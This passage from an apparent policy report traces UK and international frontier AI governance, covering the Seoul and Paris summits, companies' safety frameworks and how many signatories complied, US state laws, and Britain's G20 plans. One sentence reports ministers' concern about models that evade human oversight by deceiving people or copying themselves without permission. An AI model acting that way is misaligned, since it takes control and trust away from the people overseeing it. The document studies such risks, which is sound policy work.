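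Labour won the 2024 election after promising "binding regulation" of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. More than two years later, Parliament had not passed such a law. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the law on AI in general "patchy and confused" and said that no single body coordinated regulation.

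The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, makes the fullest case for new powers. The MPs praised AISI's work but found that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release". It also does not guarantee that companies will report incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. The MPs listed ten gaps in British rules, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models and to halt a release. They argued that elected ministers, answerable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts.

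Irving told TIME that AISI wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". He had given another reason to want a law, perhaps without meaning to. An inspector who depends on the companies' goodwill has a reason to be gentle with them, and a legal right of access would weaken that reason.

In a BBC interview in December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a law requiring independent testing, as Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported. He argued that if Britain legislated alone, it could lose access to technology developed abroad. The risk is real, because the UK is one market among many and nearly all the leading developers are in the United States or China. The committee acknowledged that most of the advanced models come from firms outside British jurisdiction.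 September's events also give Reynolds some support. The request to withhold the models came from the White House, and a British statute would have left OpenAI and Anthropic facing conflicting demands from two governments, which they might well have resolved by launching later in Britain. His argument is weaker in ordinary times, when no foreign government objects and the only obstacle is a company's wish to release quickly.

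Some proposals fall between a general testing law and the present arrangement. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* supported a narrow bill on frontier AI that would leave details such as model access to later rules. It opposed making AISI a regulator, because that would threaten AISI's standing as a trusted technical body. Parliament could meet this objection by giving the legal power to a minister or another agency and leaving the tests to AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI depend less on early access by helping to build a British industry of independent testers and by researching ways to verify what AI systems do.

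On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than human control, and he called for a G20 deal in 2027, when Britain holds the group's presidency (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). A deal that bound the United States would meet Reynolds's objection, but the American government would have to agree to it. Without such a deal, AISI can test a new model before release only if its developer, and in practice that government, allows it.

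## The summits in Seoul and Paris

The participants at Bletchley Park left their more ambitious ideas for the Korean summit, due within six months, and the French one, due in a year. Both summits opened late, Seoul in May 2024, after six and a half months, and Paris in February 2025, after fifteen months.

In the Chair's Summary, the UK government listed eight policies to take up again:

1. Give voluntary commitments a legal or regulatory footing in due course, and set common international safety standards that scientists can measure.
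2. In certain circumstances, presume that a model is dangerous until its developer proves it safe, and make it pass "gates" before release.
3. Let governments test models earlier, including early in training, and develop tools to forecast what a model will be able to do.
4. Set limits on how often a system may fail or surprise people.
5. Test AI in the places where people use it, and require an "infallible off-switch" in settings such as critical infrastructure.
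6. Weigh the dangers of open-source models against their benefits for innovation and transparency.
7. Reduce the risk of people using AI to interfere in elections.
8. Spread the benefits of AI widely and shield people from its harms.

Support for these eight ideas varied. The UK recorded agreement on the need for common standards, but it did not attribute the presumption of danger to anyone in particular, and it recorded only a debate on open models. The participants had agreed to discuss the ideas again, not to adopt them.

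### What governments agreed in Seoul

Korea and the UK co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Most of it took place online, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024). The governments produced three texts, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces in full.

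In Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed two documents, the Seoul Declaration and an annexed Statement of Intent on safety science. The UK had named the same ten countries in its testing statement at Bletchley. The Statement of Intent announced a "shared ambition" to build the network of safety institutes that met in San Francisco in November 2024. The Declaration called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", so the agenda had begun to widen before Paris.

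On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which included a plan to collaborate on guidelines for safety testing. India and Indonesia, which were both missing from the testing statement, joined this one. China, Brazil and Ireland had joined the Bletchley Declaration but are not listed in the Seoul statement. China did not rule out taking part in future, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy.

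The ministers described models that could help people outside governments make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the French summit. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, was generous in presenting this ambition as the first agreement among countries to develop shared risk thresholds.

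### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies also agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included all the companies in the Bletchley testing statement, as well as Cohere, G42, IBM, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai, a Chinese developer whose government had signed nothing at Seoul. AGORA, a policy archive, keeps a copy of the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

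Under the commitments, a company assesses a model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds, which are levels of severe risk it would find intolerable without adequate safeguards. It explains how it chose them, gives specific examples, and defines them so that people can tell whether a model has crossed one. It also describes the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds, such as changing the model's behaviour or protecting its unreleased weights from theft. If a model still reaches a threshold, the company may continue only if it judges that safeguards would bring the remaining risk back below it. If no safeguards can do this, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

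Suppose a company sets its threshold at the ability to guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, and tests show that a new model has that ability. The company might train the model to refuse, add a filter to catch requests that get past the refusals, and test again. If testers could still extract the instructions, the company would have to withhold the model.

Each company was to publish a safety framework covering all this by the French summit. It also promised to assign staff and resources to the work and to tell the public how it was carrying it out. It could withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society, but it should still share them with trusted bodies such as its home government.

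The commitments met some of the requests from Michelle Donelan's roundtable at Bletchley, since sixteen companies accepted a common outline with a deadline and a rule for stopping. They did not include the government standards or outside benchmarks that her group had also wanted. Each company chooses its own thresholds, runs its own tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. It considers outside evaluations "as appropriate" and must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part. Like the testing statement, the text also favours the government of the country where a company has its headquarters, so it gave AISI no right to examine an American model.

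### Who kept the promise

The deadline passed when the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, found that ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. It gave Anthropic the best grade, a B-, and gave six companies an F. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, breaks the group's findings down into six companies that had complied fully, four that had complied partly and six that had fallen short.

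Four more companies had signed by then or soon after: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), from METR, an American research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks among the twenty signatories. Ten of these came from the original sixteen companies, the same number that the Midas Project had credited with full or partial compliance ten months earlier. The deadline apparently prompted the willing companies to act, and few of the others followed after it passed.

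METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories that had published nothing suitable: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counted neither. These eight included all three Chinese signatories, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) pointed out, but also five companies from elsewhere.

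A published framework can also contain very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which may be natural in a young field, according to the paper. But the promises were so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. This vagueness defeats much of the purpose of publishing a framework, because the companies had agreed at Seoul that outsiders should be able to see whether a model had crossed a threshold.

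Companies may also revise their frameworks if they publish their reasons. Anthropic issued four new versions of its policy between February and May 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to two signatories, Mistral and xAI, and to DeepSeek, which had not signed. xAI failed even though it had published a framework. Mistral, the leading AI company in Europe, where AI law is strictest, came last.

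### Paris changes the subject

France held the next meeting, the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-host. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the American think tank CSIS, interprets "action" as the adoption of AI. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, compared with about 150 at Bletchley. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism and attract investors, and France announced more than €109 billion in promised investment.

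The final statement covers access to AI, jobs, energy use and market concentration. Its signatories announced a platform to support AI in the public interest, a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work, and, with the International Energy Agency, an observatory on AI's energy use. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 countries as signatories, including China and Brazil, along with the EU and the African Union Commission.

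One short paragraph of the Paris statement deals with trust and safety. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted "the voluntary commitments launched there" and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to reliable information. They did not mention risk thresholds, although ministers at Seoul had hoped to have proposals ready by then. They also did not mention the scientific report that Yoshua Bengio's team had published twelve days earlier.

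The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. The American government gave no reasons, according to the Law Gazette, but CSIS reported that it disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he was there "to talk about AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*.

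British officials said they agreed with much of the statement, but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Downing Street denied following the Americans. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. The statement does not discuss national security, so the British were right about that. Their complaint about global governance is less convincing, because the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain had promoted, was not much clearer on the subject.

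France had a good case for a wider agenda. The Paris summit responded to the main complaints about Bletchley, which were that its guest list was short and that it neglected present harms. Equity was also one of the eight policies that the Bletchley participants had promised to revisit. Macron told the summit that AI needed rules to move forward, so he was not rejecting regulation.

Critics said the organisers of the Paris summit had dropped safety just as AI systems were becoming much more capable. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the summit's declaration, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". According to CSIS, many civil society groups that had been enthusiastic after Bletchley were extremely disappointed, and discussion of losing control of AI moved to the side events. Companies that had met the Seoul deadline did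 not present their frameworks at the summit. Some European officials told CSIS they were thinking of asking for an end to the summits.

The critics were right to fault the governments for leaving out jobs and risk thresholds. A meeting of 1,000 people with around 100 side events could have covered both, and the ministers in Seoul had already set the Paris summit as the date for the thresholds. But the Trump administration had been in office for only three weeks, and it might not have supported a stronger text on safety either. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that the appetite for significant regulation "appears to have waned".

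### The deferred policies in late 2026

The table follows four of the eight policies.

| Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal footing:** voluntary commitments would need one in due course | Sixteen companies made new voluntary commitments; ministers recognised their role in setting up frameworks to manage risk | Signatories noted the voluntary commitments | Laws in force in the EU and California, and due in New York and Illinois in 2027; no international agreement |
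| **Proof of safety:** governments might presume a model dangerous until its developer proves otherwise | Companies promised to hold back a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds | Nothing | None of these laws makes a developer obtain a government's approval before release |
| **Early testing:** governments might test models during training | Companies promised to assess risks during training "as appropriate" | Nothing | Still mainly up to developers |
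| **Open models:** participants debated risks and benefits | No separate rule | Signatories favoured open models that comply with national rules | EU law spares open models some duties unless they pose systemic risk |

Legislatures provided the legal footing. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2025. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Companies can comply by following a code of practice, whose signatories commit to adopting a "state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework". METR (2025) drew on the code and on California's SB 53 to draft a template framework for developers.

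SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as The Paypers (2026) reported in *New York RAISE Act*. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

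These laws make part of the Seoul promise a legal duty. Stelling and colleagues observe that lawmakers increasingly use companies' frameworks to hold the companies accountable, so the Seoul summit may have helped by making such frameworks common. It is harder to credit Bletchley, because the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, both before the summit. The Chair's Summary mentions the Act among the national and regional approaches that participants described. California's legislators passed SB 53 after the governor vetoed their stricter bill in 2024.

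No legislature in the table has adopted the presumption that a model is dangerous. The closest thing to a check before release in 2026 was the White House's informal control over new American models, but it did not include a general rule requiring companies to prove a model safe.

Equity fared best of the other four policies, because the governments at both Seoul and Paris gave it a prominent place. On elections, the companies at Seoul promised tools to help people recognise AI-generated images and audio, and the Paris signatories promised more work on reliable information. The ministers at Seoul mentioned "meaningful human oversight", a weaker safeguard than an infallible off-switch. Neither summit set a limit on how often an AI system may fail.

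### New Delhi and the G20

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The title again omitted "safety". Switzerland is due to host the next one in Geneva in 2027.

Britain has meanwhile turned to the G20, a group of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. In September 2026 Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency and seek common principles and standards, as B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) reported. He wanted to present Britain as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026).

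By 30 November the plan was called the "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out its four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it. AISI was to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

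The announcement returns to the first of the eight policies, common safety standards, three years after Bletchley. It does not mention proof of safety before release or testing during training, and it leaves open whether the compact would be binding.

*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026), published by the think tank Chatham House, argued that Britain can use the G20 presidency to lead on preventing a loss of control over AI, but needs both the United States and China on board. That has been hard to achieve, since China did not sign at Seoul and the United States did not sign at Paris. Both belong to the G20, which works by consensus, so either could block or weaken a deal. Britain has also decided to seek this agreement before passing its own AI law, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026), so long G20 negotiations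 would delay British legislation too.
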